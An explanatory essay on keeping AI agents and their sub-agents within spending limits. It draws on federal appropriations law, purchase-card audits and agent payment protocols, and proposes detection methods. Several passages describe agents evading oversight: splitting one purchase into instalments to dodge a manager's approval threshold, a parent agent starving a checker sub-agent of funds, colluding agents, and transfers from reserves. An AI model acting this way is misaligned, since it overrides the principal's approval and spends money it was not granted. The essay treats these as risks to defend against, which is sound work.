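A category that only sorts spending for reports does not limit that spending. OMB has such categories for federal programmes, and they are not subject to the Antideficiency Act. Similarly, tagging each sub-agent's costs for a dashboard does not limit what the sub-agent can spend.

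### Why the money comes in portions

Congress created the power to apportion in 1905. For money with an end date, the law requires OMB to set a rate of spending that keeps the agency from needing more before the period ends. If an agency spends its whole year's money by March, Congress must either let a service stop or pay for it again. Apportioning by quarter prevents this, and apportioning by project stops an overrun on one project from using up another's money. OMB can also combine the two.

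The portions don't have to be equal. *Office of Management and Budget*, a page on the apportionment-tracking website OpenOMB, shows how OMB divided its own $144 million for fiscal year 2025. It released about $65.3 million for the first quarter, $18.6 million for the second, $60.1 million for the third and nothing for the fourth. The office could still operate in the fourth quarter because unspent money from earlier quarters normally remains available.

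A principal can use the same method to limit early losses. If the principal releases a $100 budget at $25 a week, a faulty agent can lose at most $25 in the first week and $50 by the end of the second. The protection weakens if the agent is slow to start, because unspent portions build up as they do with rollover.

OMB must review each apportionment at least four times a year. Agencies can usually record a decrease of any size in their resources without a new apportionment, but they generally need OMB's approval for an increase of more than $400,000 or 2 percent of the account's resources, whichever is lower. A parent agent could similarly let its sub-agents return money freely but require them to ask before taking more.

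An office that releases money in portions can also withhold it. OMB can set aside multi-year money for future years under what it calls Category C. Ford and Lindgrensavage (2026), in *Breaking Down OMB's Growing Use of Category C*, found that the number of apportionments with money in this category rose from 258 in fiscal year 2024 to 374 in 2025, or from 3.9 to 6.1 percent of the total. In 25 accounts that had never had Category C money in the public data, which begin in 2022, they judge that OMB was in effect making cuts the administration had proposed. The Antideficiency Act allows reserves only for contingencies, for savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where a law specifically provides for them, but the administration reads its authority much more broadly.

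A parent agent that controls the release of money could similarly withhold it from a sub-agent that the principal wanted, such as one that checks the parent's work. The principal should fund that sub-agent directly.

### The condition a divided budget must meet

Let *G* be the original grant, *P* the amount the parent keeps, *S*₁ to *S*ₙ the amounts the sub-agents hold, and *X* everything spent so far. The system must satisfy

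*P* + *S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ + *X* ≤ *G*

at every moment, and no agent may hold a negative amount. Money on reservation counts as held until the agent spends it.

Suppose a parent agent with a $100 limit creates four sub-agents and copies that limit into each one's instructions. The sub-agents can now spend $400 between them, and the parent's own spending could bring the total to $500. If each sub-agent spends $60, they have spent $240 of the principal's money, yet each one's records show $40 remaining under its limit.

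Now suppose the parent divides the money, keeping $20 and giving each sub-agent $20:

| Step | Parent | A | B | C | D | Spent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent divides the money | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 | $100 |
| A spends $15 | $20 | $5 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $15 | $100 |
| A finishes and returns $5 | $25 | $0 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $15 | $100 |
| Parent gives B another $10 | $15 | $0 | $30 | $20 | $20 | $15 | $100 |

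The total stays at $100 however the agents move the money, so software can check it after every step. The parent can also give B another $10 without putting more of the principal's money at risk, because the $10 comes out of the parent's own budget.

Dividing a budget can leave one agent short while others still have money. At the end of the table, C cannot make a $30 purchase, although the agents still hold $85 between them. The parent keeps a reserve for such cases. Alternatively, the sub-agents can share one balance that each checks before it spends, but then one faulty sub-agent can use up the money for all of them.

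The condition limits only total spending. Four sub-agents could still each pay a quarter of a bill that would have needed approval as a single payment.

### Ceilings and running balances

Some designs give a sub-agent a spending ceiling, and others give it the money itself. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which gives each agent a signed token stating what it may do and how much it may spend. When an agent delegates, it adds a signed block to the token for the sub-agent, and that block may lower the spending ceiling but not raise it. Anyone who receives the token can verify the whole chain in about a millisecond or less, without contacting a central server.

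The ceiling applies to each token separately, and the protocol leaves tracking and limiting total spending to the software that runs the agents. By default, a chain can contain three delegations. If every agent creates four sub-agents, there can be 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 sub-agents, each with a valid ceiling of $100. Even if they all stay within their ceilings, they can spend $8,400 from a grant of $100.

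Prakash tested the protocol with 600 attacks of six kinds, and it rejected all of them. The attacks included forged tokens and attempts to use a tool the parent had not delegated, but none used several valid tokens to spend more than the original grant. A token can carry a record of what a finished task cost, though by default the agent that did the work reports the figure.

Concordat, a Python library for building agents, instead deducts a sub-agent's allowance of tokens, tool calls and dollars from the parent agent's when the parent delegates work (Sikaroudi, 2026). If the parent has a limit on a resource, the library won't create a sub-agent without one, since the parent could otherwise escape its own limit by delegating.

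An early version of Concordat accepted negative allowances. A parent with $100 could give a sub-agent −$50 and be left with $150. The two figures still add up to $100, but the parent can spend $150 while the sub-agent spends nothing, so the condition has to rule out negative amounts. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version. Concordat also has no built-in model prices, so the developer's own software has to report each dollar cost, and unreported costs do not reduce the budget.

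*AESP* (Wang, 2026) presents a payment protocol that links the two budgets more closely. The protocol reserves the sub-agent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget and also debits the parent for every payment the sub-agent makes. The debit has to come out of the reserved amount, or each payment would reduce the parent's budget twice. Recording each payment against the parent is useful because the protocol's limits cover rolling periods, such as the last 24 hours. Suppose a sub-agent spends $20 in the morning and the principal removes the sub-agent at noon. If the payment appeared only in the sub-agent's record, the parent could recover the whole reservation and spend the same $20 again that afternoon.

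AESP also requires the principal to sign every sub-agent's certificate and spending policy. The principal can therefore control how many agents can spend, but this would be impractical for a parent agent that creates dozens of short-lived helpers an hour. AIP suits that kind of work better, as long as other software keeps the running total.

### When sub-agents share a counter

In Khan's test of three simultaneous model calls, each call came from a separate sub-agent. Besides the unlocked and locked counters, the test included a second locked counter, written in the programming language Rust, and a budget that the parent divided into three parts. Each call needed 31 units (thousandths of a cent) to start.

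| Design | Budget | Runs that overspent | Calls allowed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock (Python) | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Python) | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
| Divided budget with type checking (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Divided budget with type checking (Rust) | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 |

Dividing a budget of 60 units among three sub-agents prevented overspending, but none could start, because each received 20 units and needed 31. With a budget of 100, each received 33 and all three finished, using 69 units in total.

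An ordinary number in a program is easy to copy, so two sub-agents can end up with the same $100. Khan's Rust software gives the budget an affine type, which means the program can use each budget value at most once. Splitting a budget produces two smaller ones and destroys the original. A correctly locked counter controls spending just as well, but the type system helps when a programmer forgets the lock.

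The compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, enforces this rule. It rejected all three faulty programs that Khan wrote: one gave the same budget to two sub-agents, one tried to copy a budget, and one used the parent's budget after splitting it. In Python, a program with the equivalent mistake runs and may pass its tests. Khan found that the unlocked counter overspent only when the three calls together cost more than the budget, so a developer who tested it with a generous budget would miss the error.

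The experiment shows how the fault works but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Khan built a minimal version of the fault, and the 30 runs of each design were again nearly identical. The locked Rust counter also ran with a shorter prompt that used 1 unit per call, although the counter reserved the same 31 units. Few developers can use the typed version today, since none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust.

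The compiler's guarantee also covers only one program. Sub-agents that run on different machines, or belong to different companies, have to move money by sending messages.

### Lost replies, repeated messages and late payments

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how a correctly divided budget can still fail:

1. A principal authorises two payments, and the parent lets sub-agents A and B make one each.
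2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives.
4. After waiting for a while, the parent assumes that A has failed and takes back its allowance.
5. B receives that allowance and makes another payment.
6. A's original payment goes through.

The agents have made three payments when they were authorized to make only two. Until the last step, the parent's records showed two of two payments and met the condition. The mistake was to treat A's allowance as unspent when nobody knew whether A had spent it.

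OMB does not let a federal agency commit user fees before the agency has collected them, even if OMB has already included them in the apportionment. AESP similarly keeps money reserved after a signed transaction has left the system, because the agent could still submit the transaction later.

Zhu and Wang turn this caution into a general method. Before a sub-agent sends a payment request, it makes a lasting record of the recipient and the most the payment could cost, and moves that amount into quarantine. The money can leave quarantine in only three ways:

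- An authenticated receipt shows that the payment succeeded. The system records the actual cost and releases the rest.
- The payment gateway, the service that every payment must pass through, proves that the payment did not happen and no longer can. The system returns the whole amount.
- Nobody can find out what happened. The system writes the money off permanently.

Quarantined money is never released just because time has passed. In the earlier example with $100, suppose A requests a payment of at most $15 and gets no response. A then has $5 available and $15 in quarantine, while the parent and the other three sub-agents hold the remaining $80. If a receipt for $14 arrives a week later, the system records $14 as spent and returns $1 to A.

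The full accounting rule is

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = *G*.

Money is "in transit" when it has left one agent's balance but not yet reached another's. A ledger can balance even when a real payment is missing from it, so Zhu and Wang add a second rule that every actual payment must match exactly one reserved amount, and no two payments may share one. Settled charges plus the largest possible cost of every uncertain payment must also stay within the grant.

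If the parent sends B $20, gets no acknowledgement and sends the same message again, B could end up with $40. To prevent this, each transfer or payment carries an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the sender repeats the message. The receiver acts on each label only once. The same method prevents a duplicate receipt from returning unused money twice.

A parent may also replace a sub-agent that was only slow. To stop the old one from making new payments, the system gives each holder of an allowance a generation number, which Zhu and Wang call an epoch, and the gateway refuses requests with an old number. This doesn't cancel payments the gateway has already accepted, so the money for them has to stay in quarantine after the replacement starts work.

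Two sub-agents might also ask the same specialist to combine their results, and both might pass on a reference to the same $20. Software that adds up incoming budgets would give the specialist $40. Zhu and Wang track where each dollar came from, so the specialist receives it only once.

Agents that have lost contact with each other cannot all spend safely from the same balance. Suppose A and B lose contact while $20 remains in a shared account. Neither can tell whether the other has spent the money, so if both are allowed to spend, they can spend $40 in total. The parent agent has to divide the money before the connection fails, for example by assigning $10 to each, but then neither can make a $15 purchase until contact returns. The more often agents lose contact, the stronger the case for dividing the budget in advance instead of letting them share a balance.

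Zhu and Wang prove that their method keeps spending within the grant, assuming, among other things, that agents can pay only through the gateway and that the records survive a crash. They also checked a limited set of event sequences by computer and ran two processes that crashed at chosen points. Spending stayed within the grant in every sequence they tested, and the checks caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. They have not tested the method in a live payment service.

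The hardest assumption to meet in practice is probably that the gateway can prove a payment did not happen. For example, a seller that accepts orders by email may never confirm whether it received one. If a parent has five unconfirmed orders of up to $15 each, it cannot use $75 of its $100 and may have to write off money that nobody spent.

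## Splitting one purchase into several, and how to catch it

Splitting means dividing one purchase into several so that each stays below a limit. A person, a single agent, or several sub-agents that share a bill can do it. American auditors have looked for splitting in government purchase-card records for years. Their reports describe how it happens, what causes it, and how often a simple check raises a false alarm.

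### The federal ban

Federal employees use purchase cards for small official purchases. They can buy without competing quotes if the price seems reasonable and doesn't exceed a limit called the micro-purchase threshold. The general threshold started at $2,500. It rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*, and to $15,000 on 1 October 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Inflation Adjustment of Acquisition-Related Thresholds* (2025). Older audits therefore involve much smaller sums.

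Part 13 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, forbids officials to break down "requirements" that together exceed a threshold into several smaller purchases "merely to" avoid the rules for larger ones. The ban therefore applies to what the agency needs, not to what it pays at one time, and it depends on why the official divided the purchase. Auditors can easily add up payments, but they have to investigate the need and the reason.

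### What the audits found

The most informative audit is VA OIG's *Review of Potential Inappropriate Split Purchasing* (2016), from the inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Auditors searched 38,192 card transactions from the VA's New Jersey hospitals for purchases by one cardholder from one vendor on one day that together exceeded $3,000. They flagged 5,641 transactions, checked the paperwork for a sample of 76, and found that 64 of them (84 percent) were parts of split purchases. At that rate, the flagged transactions would include about 4,750 split transactions worth $8.9 million over a year and a half.

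Other audits found very different shares, partly because the auditors chose their samples in different ways:

| Audit | Purchases examined | Found split | Cause or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA OIG, New Jersey | 76 flagged by a same-day, same-vendor rule | 64 | Disregard for controls and weak oversight |
| VA, St. Louis | 268 from one building contractor, after a complaint | 178 | Staff misunderstood what counts as one purchase |
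| VA medical centre | 130 | 37 | Approving officials did not monitor cardholders adequately |
| GAO, government-wide | 7 that looked like splits | 0 | The purchases met separate needs |
| National Archives | 49 high-risk transactions | 1 pair | The agency had not acted on a 2019 recommendation |

None of these shares describes government purchasing in general. In the audit of the medical centre, 37 of 130 sampled purchases were splits, according to the news site FEDweek, but the auditors projected only about 100 improper purchases among 5,100, or 2 percent.

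The National Archives case is the simplest. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) describes two payments, of $3,209.77 and $2,584.94, made to one merchant one minute apart for a single truck shipment to a presidential library. Each was below the cardholder's $5,000 limit, but together they came to $5,794.71. The merchant had invoiced them together, and the cardholder's request form listed both.

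In New Jersey, at least ten of the cardholders said they knew the policy on using the cards, and eight of those ten split purchases anyway. In St. Louis the cause was a misunderstanding, which VA OIG's *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (2018) traces to a training session in 2010 or 2011. According to a former chief of engineering, accounting staff said at the session that the same work in a different room or building was a separate purchase. So one cardholder made six purchases, totaling almost $15,000, to install fire barriers in six rooms of one building. All the staff involved had completed their required card training.

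Officials can also miss splits when the purchases are routine. VA OIG (2017) found that officials in another region had approved purchases of the same restroom supplies year after year without questioning them, although the contract had expired.

GAO reached the opposite conclusion in a case that resembles the one in St. Louis. In *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), it accepted two payments that a cardholder had made to one merchant on the same day for maintenance on military housing, because the work was on different housing units. A reviewer could not tell from the payment records alone why six rooms are one purchase and two housing units are two. In St. Louis, the staff were installing fire barriers after a safety survey had found inadequate fire protection, and the inspector general treated the work as one requirement, but two homes can need repairs on the same day by coincidence.

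Splitting can also affect a whole country's procurement figures. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studied a Czech reform that created new contract-value thresholds, below which officials could choose which firms to invite instead of holding an open competition. Contracts then clustered just below the thresholds, and those contracts went unusually often to firms with anonymous owners. Some of this clustering may not have been splitting, because an official can also get below a threshold by underestimating a contract's value or leaving something out of it.

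### An $1,800 instrument in four payments

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier examples turns its $500 limit per payment into an approval threshold, so that any larger payment needs the manager's approval. It keeps the limits of ten payments a day and $5,000 a month. The agent is trying to buy an $1,800 instrument, and the seller accepts four payments of $450.

| Payment | Against the $500 threshold | Month's total, against the $5,000 cap | Total to this seller, against $500 |
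|---|---|---|---|
| First | $450, passes | $450, passes | $450, passes |
| Second | $450, passes | $900, passes | $900, waits for the manager |
| Third | $450, passes | $1,350, passes | – |
| Fourth | $450, passes | $1,800, passes | – |

The monthly cap still limits the laboratory's loss to $5,000 a month. But the laboratory set the $500 threshold so that a person would decide on large purchases, and nobody decided on this one. An agent that can split purchases freely can spend everything left under a cumulative cap on one purchase without anyone's approval. Here that is up to $5,000, and the agent can finish in one day under the ten-a-day limit.

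Lowering the threshold barely helps. With a $200 threshold, the agent can still buy the instrument in one day with nine payments. With a $100 threshold, it needs eighteen payments and has to continue the next day, but the manager has to approve every $120 box of gloves. A monthly cap of $1,500 would block the purchase but leave less for ordinary supplies.

The last column of the table uses an aggregation rule, which counts related payments as one when applying a limit. With this rule, the manager hears about the instrument at the second payment, after the agent has already paid $450. If the seller won't refund that deposit, the manager may approve the rest just to avoid losing it.

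The laboratory can avoid this by applying the threshold to obligations instead of outlays. An agent that signs an instalment agreement has committed $1,800 on the first day, so the software should compare $1,800 with the threshold before the first payment. This works when there is one agreement with a stated total. If the agent orders the instrument as four separate parts, no single agreement covers the total, so the laboratory still needs the aggregation rule.

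An agent could split a purchase without intending to deceive the manager. If it is told to obtain the instrument and a payment of $1,800 fails, trying smaller payments is an obvious next step. The laboratory should therefore say in the prompt that the threshold applies to the whole purchase, even if it is paid for in instalments or bought in parts. That would deal with a misunderstanding like the one in St. Louis, but not with an agent that disregards the instruction.

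Researchers have identified the problem for AI agents but have published little evidence of it in practice. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey systems that agents use to pay each other on blockchains (shared public ledgers). They conclude that a series of individually valid payments can break the intended limits through "repetition, fragmentation, or timing manipulation". They add that colluding agents could divide the payments among themselves while each keeps to its own rules.

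The survey bases this conclusion on analysis of how the systems work and gives no observed case of an agent splitting a purchase. It cites a paper on emotional tactics in debt collection between agents to support its claim that strategic agents would make the problem worse. The survey also overstates the gap somewhat. It says authorisation policies do not capture cumulative spending, yet its list of existing policies includes cumulative spending bounds and rate limits. Those bounds would hold the laboratory's agent to $5,000 but would not, by themselves, treat four payments of $450 as one purchase.

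Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems should consider how much an agent has spent, how often it has paid, and whom it has paid. An aggregation rule is a simple way to do this.

### Which payments to count together

VA guidance, which VA OIG quotes in the St. Louis review, lists four patterns that can indicate a split:

- One cardholder buys several times from the same vendor on the same day.
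- One cardholder buys the same or similar items from several vendors on the same day.
- One cardholder buys similar items over a period of time, from one vendor or several.
- Several cardholders under the same approving official buy the same or similar items within a short time.

A pattern counts as a split only if the total exceeds the single-purchase limit and the cardholder knew the full requirement when making the first purchase. Software can check the total but usually can't determine what the cardholder knew, so any automatic rule based on these patterns will sometimes stop honest purchases.

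The patterns combine four things that payments may have in common, and each causes its own kind of false alarm:

| Payments share | What the rule finds | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payee | Instalments and repeat orders from one seller | Parts bought from different sellers | Routine orders from a general supplier |
| A purpose | Parts of one project, whoever sells them | Parts with misleading descriptions | Two projects that need the same item |
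| A time window | Payments close together | Payments spread over a longer period | A busy day of unrelated purchases |
| A principal | Payments divided among agents or cards | Accounts the system cannot see | Separate departments with similar needs |

**Payee.** Suppose the laboratory adds up all payments to one seller over a rolling 30 days, which avoids the reset at the end of a calendar month. If the agent orders $180 of gloves and pipette tips from its usual supplier every week, the third order brings the total to $540 and has to wait for the manager's approval. The laboratory can avoid this delay by approving the weekly orders in advance, with their own ceiling, and leaving them out of the count. Similarly, the New Jersey auditors found staff splitting payments for lawn care and laboratory testing, and said the hospitals should have had competitive contracts for these recurring services.

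Grouping purchases by purpose comes closest to the federal ban, which applies to requirements, but it is also the hardest to automate because somebody has to decide how broadly to define a purpose. The six St. Louis purchases count as one if the purpose is "fire barriers for this building" and as six if it is "fire barriers for this room." For equipment, the laboratory could count items together if they are useful only in combination, such as a microscope's body, stage and lens. It should not rely on the agent's descriptions, since an agent that describes each part as a separate project would escape the rule. The seller's item codes, the delivery address and a project number assigned by the manager are better evidence.

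**Time.** A same-day rule would catch the two payments at the National Archives, but not an instrument that the laboratory's agent buys in weekly instalments. In New Jersey, a cardholder paid for the renovation of a single building with 135 purchase-card transactions over two years. They totalled $323,453, an average of about $2,400 each. He said he had been told to use the card for this. A longer window catches more of the payments for such a project but also includes more unrelated purchases.

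If a principal has several agents, or one agent with both a card and a wallet, the principal or a service that every payment passes through has to keep the combined record. An agent's own record is not enough, and a card company can add up the payments on its cards but generally can't see the wallet. In a large company, a combined record will group many unrelated purchases, so the company may want to combine payments by different agents only when they also share an item or a project.

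The choice of matching rule can greatly change the results. For the year to June 2023, VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) grouped transactions with the same date, cardholder and card number whose total exceeded $10,000. It found 12,144 potential splits, comprising more than 47,000 transactions worth over $188 million. The auditors did not examine individual transactions to see which were really splits. In an earlier assessment of 2019 spending, auditors matched transactions by date, merchant, card number and amount, and reported about 226,000 potential splits worth more than $560 million, according to FEDweek. The two counts may use different units, but even the dollar amounts differ by a factor of three. VA purchasing might have improved between the assessments, but we cannot tell from these figures because the matching rules differed.

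### How many alarms are false

In New Jersey, 12 of the 76 flagged transactions turned out not to be splits, so about one alarm in six was false. All seven of the purchases GAO flagged as suspicious were false alarms. Seven is a small number, but I would expect such a difference even if the rules were equally good, because a larger share of alarms is false where splitting is rarer.

Suppose a rule flags 90 percent of split purchases and 2 percent of honest ones. If one purchase in ten is part of a split, about 83 percent of the flags are correct. If one in a thousand is, about 4 percent are correct, and the approver reviews about 22 honest purchases for every split one. A principal who copies a rule from an organisation where splitting is common may therefore find that nearly all the flags are false if splitting is rare among their own purchases.

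Human review can fail when there are too many flags to review. The VA allows an official who approves prosthetics purchases to oversee up to 40 card accounts. VA OIG found 14 officials who oversaw more than that and were responsible for about 326,400 transactions in a year. That is more than 23,000 each, or around 90 every working day, so an official is unlikely to notice that two of them are parts of one purchase.

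The laboratory can save the manager's time by responding differently to strong and weak signs of splitting. The software could hold a payment when the agent has already paid the same seller that day and the total exceeds $500. Payments made within 30 days of each other that share only a broad purpose could go on a weekly list for the manager to read. The laboratory would lose some money to splits it discovers late, but the monthly cap limits that loss.

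### How Europe counts small payments

European payment law already limits small payments that nobody checks one by one. Under technical standards the European Commission adopted in 2017, a payer normally has to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a card and a PIN. Small payments can skip this step, but only until their total value or their number reaches a limit.

| Type of payment | Largest single payment | Sum since the last identity check | Number since the last identity check |
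|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 | 5 |
| Online | €30 | €100 | 5 |

A payment company has to apply only one of the two cumulative limits, and which one is stricter depends on the size of the payments. Five online payments of €2 use up the limit on number after only €10, whereas the limit on the sum would allow fifty. With payments of €30, the limit on the sum is stricter. Read literally, the standards' reference to *previous* payments leaves out the one in progress. An online payer who has spent exactly €100 could then spend another €30 under the limit on the sum, for a total of €130. The limit on number would allow six payments of €30, for a total of €180.

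A payer who reaches the limit can still make the payment by passing the identity check, and the count then restarts from zero. The limit is therefore an approval threshold for a series of payments, which the laboratory's monthly cap could not provide.

Suppose the laboratory copies this rule and allows payments of up to $500 without approval, as long as the previous payments since the manager's last approval total no more than $1,000. The agent can make the first three $450 payments for the instrument, because the previous payments total $0, $450 and $900. The fourth needs the manager's approval, because the previous payments total $1,350. If the laboratory also counts the current payment, the third needs approval, because it would bring the total to $1,350.

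In both versions, the payment that reaches the limit may have nothing to do with the purchase being split. This weakness matters less in the European system, where the main danger is a thief with somebody else's card, and an identity check on any payment will expose the thief. The laboratory needs to decide whether to buy an instrument, but the payment that reaches the limit might be for a box of gloves. If the approval screen shows only that payment, the manager will approve the gloves, the count will return to zero, and the agent can finish paying for the instrument. The screen should therefore list every payment since the last approval, grouped by seller.

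The contactless count also applies to each payment instrument separately, so a person with two cards has two counts. An agent with several cards or payment tokens would have the same advantage unless the principal adds their counts together.

### Whether intent should matter

American law on cash deposits also deals with splitting, and it separates adding up the deposits from deciding whether anyone is to blame. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several cash deposits on one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them together and report them if the total exceeds $10,000, whatever the depositor's reasons.

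Structuring means breaking up cash transactions to evade the report, and it is a crime even if the money is lawful. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 learned that it would have to report a large cash payment, so he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each at different banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that structuring itself was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to evade the report.

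A pattern of deposits is weak proof of that purpose. A small shop may deposit $8,000 or $9,000 every few days because that is what it takes in. The Internal Revenue Service had seized money from some account holders on suspicion of structuring, and in 2014 it announced it would generally stop doing so when the money came from a lawful source.

An agent's principal can divide the question in the same way. The software should add up related payments and hold the next one whatever the agent's reason, because a hold is not an accusation and only delays an honest purchase. The reason matters when the principal decides how to respond. If the laboratory needed one filter and found a week later that it needed another, the manager can simply approve the second. If the agent knew the full price from the start, the manager should find out whether the instructions were unclear and perhaps lower the agent's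 limits.

The VA's condition that the buyer knew the full requirement at the first purchase is useful here because an agent usually leaves records. The manager can check whether the agent had a quote for $1,800 before it made the first $450 payment. If the agent tried to pay $1,800, failed, and paid $450 a minute later, that is stronger evidence, and software can look for that sequence. The agent's explanation is less reliable than the order of events, since a language model can produce a plausible reason after the fact.

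### Testing for too many payments just below a limit

An auditor with many payments can test for splitting without knowing which ones belong together. The auditor sorts the payments by amount into bands of equal width and checks whether the band just below the limit holds more payments than expected from the neighbouring bands. The economist Justin McCrary published a formal version of this test in 2008. It fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the limit and checks for a jump between the two curves at the limit.

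Suppose a university gives all its purchasing agents an approval threshold of $500. An auditor compares the first quarter under the threshold with the quarter before it (the figures are invented):

| Size of payment | Quarter before the threshold | Quarter with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $425.01–$450 | 38 | 40 |
| $450.01–$475 | 35 | 36 |
| $475.01–$500 | 62 | 94 |
| $500.01–$525 | 31 | 29 |
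| $525.01–$550 | 30 | 27 |

The second quarter had 94 payments between $475.01 and $500, 61 more than the roughly 33 expected from the neighbouring bands. If payments are independent, a count that averages 33 typically varies by about 6 (the square root of 33), so chance cannot plausibly explain the excess.

Sellers' prices can explain nearly half of the apparent excess, however. Many things cost $499 or $495, and the same band already held 62 payments before the threshold existed, about 29 more than expected from the neighbouring bands. The increase from 62 to 94 is better evidence of splitting. Chance alone would typically make two such counts differ by about 12 or 13, and would produce a difference of 32 or more, in either direction, only about once in a hundred comparisons.

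The auditor still doesn't know whether the 32 extra payments came from splits. Cheaper substitutes probably don't explain most of the increase. If agents had chosen $495 models instead of $520 ones to avoid waiting for approval, the bands just above $500 should have lost about as many payments as the band below gained, but they lost only five in total. The extra payments could be pieces of much larger purchases, or the university might have needed more $499 items that quarter. To find out, the auditor has to read the receipts, starting with payments to the same seller on the same day.

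Lowering the threshold to $450 for a quarter would show the university more clearly why payments cluster. Those that cluster because of sellers' prices will stay around $499, while those that cluster because of the threshold will move to just under $450. The American contracts that Carril studied clustered below the old threshold and then below the new one, which sellers' prices alone would not explain.

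The test would not detect the laboratory's instrument purchase, because payments of $450 are two bands below the limit and four of them would hardly change the count. Equal instalments are often well below a threshold, so the auditor should also look for identical amounts paid repeatedly to one seller. The test also requires many payments, and a laboratory that makes thirty in a quarter has too few. Its manager can sort them by seller and read the list in a few minutes, and four payments of $450 to the same instrument maker would be easy to spot.

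## Ways round a ceiling other than splitting

An agent that never splits a purchase can still cost its principal more than its spending ceiling. Somebody may raise the ceiling or transfer extra money into the budget it covers. The agent may also use money or labour from outside the grant, or take on costs the ceiling doesn't count, such as by signing a contract with payment due next year. Federal agencies have tried all of these, and Congress has passed laws against most of them.

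### Changing the grant

An agency that runs short can ask Congress for a supplemental appropriation, which is extra money for the current year. Congress has to pass this as a law, so the ceiling rises only if the body that set it agrees. An agency that gets nothing extra has to ration what it has by reasonable and consistent rules. After a drought in 1980, for example, the Small Business Administration did not have enough money for its disaster loans. It tightened its rules and capped loans at 60 percent of the actual physical loss, rather than lending to whoever applied first.

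A principal can give an agent a rationing rule in advance. If the laboratory's agent has $900 left and $1,500 of orders to place, the rule could be to supply the experiments already under way and report the other orders as unfilled. An agent without such a rule has more reason to look for money elsewhere.

An agency that reaches a ceiling may have money in another account. Moving money from one appropriation to another is called a transfer, and an agency may make one only if a statute allows it. Without such a statute, even a short loan between accounts breaks the rule. In a case GAO decided in 1992, the US Information Agency wanted to spend $4.6 million on an exhibition, but the account that could pay for exhibitions had too little left. The agency used its radio construction money instead and called this a reprogramming, which needs no statute. GAO rejected the label because the radio appropriation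 did not cover exhibitions.

Where Congress allows transfers, it commonly limits their size. The Department of Agriculture may take no more than 7 percent out of one appropriation and, except in extraordinary emergencies, may add no more than 7 percent to another. Suppose the laboratory has $5,000 for supplies and $1,000 for software and copies both limits. The agent could take $350 out of supplies but add only $70 to software, so it could move at most $70 from supplies to software. The payment system has to calculate both percentages from the original amounts. If it used the current balances instead, ten transfers at the limit would raise the software account to about $1,967.

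Transferred money also keeps its original purpose and expiry date unless a law provides otherwise. The Library of Congress once argued that other agencies' annual money lost its expiry date when it entered a Library fund that had none, but the Comptroller General disagreed. A wallet has no such built-in rule. If the laboratory's agent moves $300 from an account that expires on 31 March into a wallet with no end date, it can spend the $300 in April unless the software tracks the original expiry date.

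Moving money between two of the agent's own accounts leaves the total unchanged. The problem is serious when the agent can move money out of an account it was never meant to spend from. If the laboratory keeps $40,000 in reserve and the agent can transfer it to a $5,000 wallet, the laboratory could lose up to $45,000.

Reprogramming shifts money within a single appropriation, and agencies are generally free to do it. Riccard and Fiorentino (2023), in *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations*, list the changes for which Congress may require advance notice, including shifts above a set size, creating or ending a programme, moving offices and staff, and contracting work out. A lump-sum appropriation has no internal lines to compare, so GAO looks for them in the agency's budget request and the committee reports. The laboratory could have its agent file a similar plan, with, say, $3,000 for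 chemicals and $2,000 for plastics, and give a day's notice before moving more than $500 between them, so that the manager has time to stop the change.

Congress has also written clauses that let its committees approve or refuse a change. The Supreme Court held in 1983, in an immigration case, that Congress cannot keep such a veto, so the clauses no longer bind anyone. The effect on the rest of a provision is less clear. RedState's *USDA Overhaul Put on Hold As Judge Sides With Congress* (2026) reports a ruling of 13 October on the reorganisation of the Department of Agriculture. The department and the unions suing it agreed that the committee approval clauses were unconstitutional. The department argued that it could therefore go ahead, but the judge concluded that the underlying spending restrictions still applied, and temporarily halted office closures and compulsory relocations in eight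 parts of the department.

An agent's principal faces the same question when the approval service goes offline, because payments that need approval must either go through or stop. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that stops them. Its controls run outside the model and refuse an action if they cannot verify the agent's authority. This is the safer default for money, though it also blocks legitimate purchases until the service returns.

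### Automatic refills

Many sellers of prepaid credit will charge the customer's card for more credits whenever the balance runs low. This is like Congress promising a supplemental appropriation every time an agency runs out of money.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing-software company Maxio, spent $1,000 on a coding project in one weekend. He had set the balance to refill in steps of $1,000 and noticed the total while out at dinner. Many Maxio staff need approval to exceed their limits, but Jenkins had no limit. A month later, Maxio launched a product that lets software companies sell credits with automatic top-ups. It can also alert customers before their credits run out (Bacudo, 2026, *Maxio launches Wallets for prepaid credit tracking*).

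Smaller refills do not solve the problem. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an agent that went into a loop on a home computer while its owner was travelling in Europe. OpenAI charged $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days. The nearly 100 charges came to just under $500 and were not refunded. A $500 approval threshold would not have stopped any of them.

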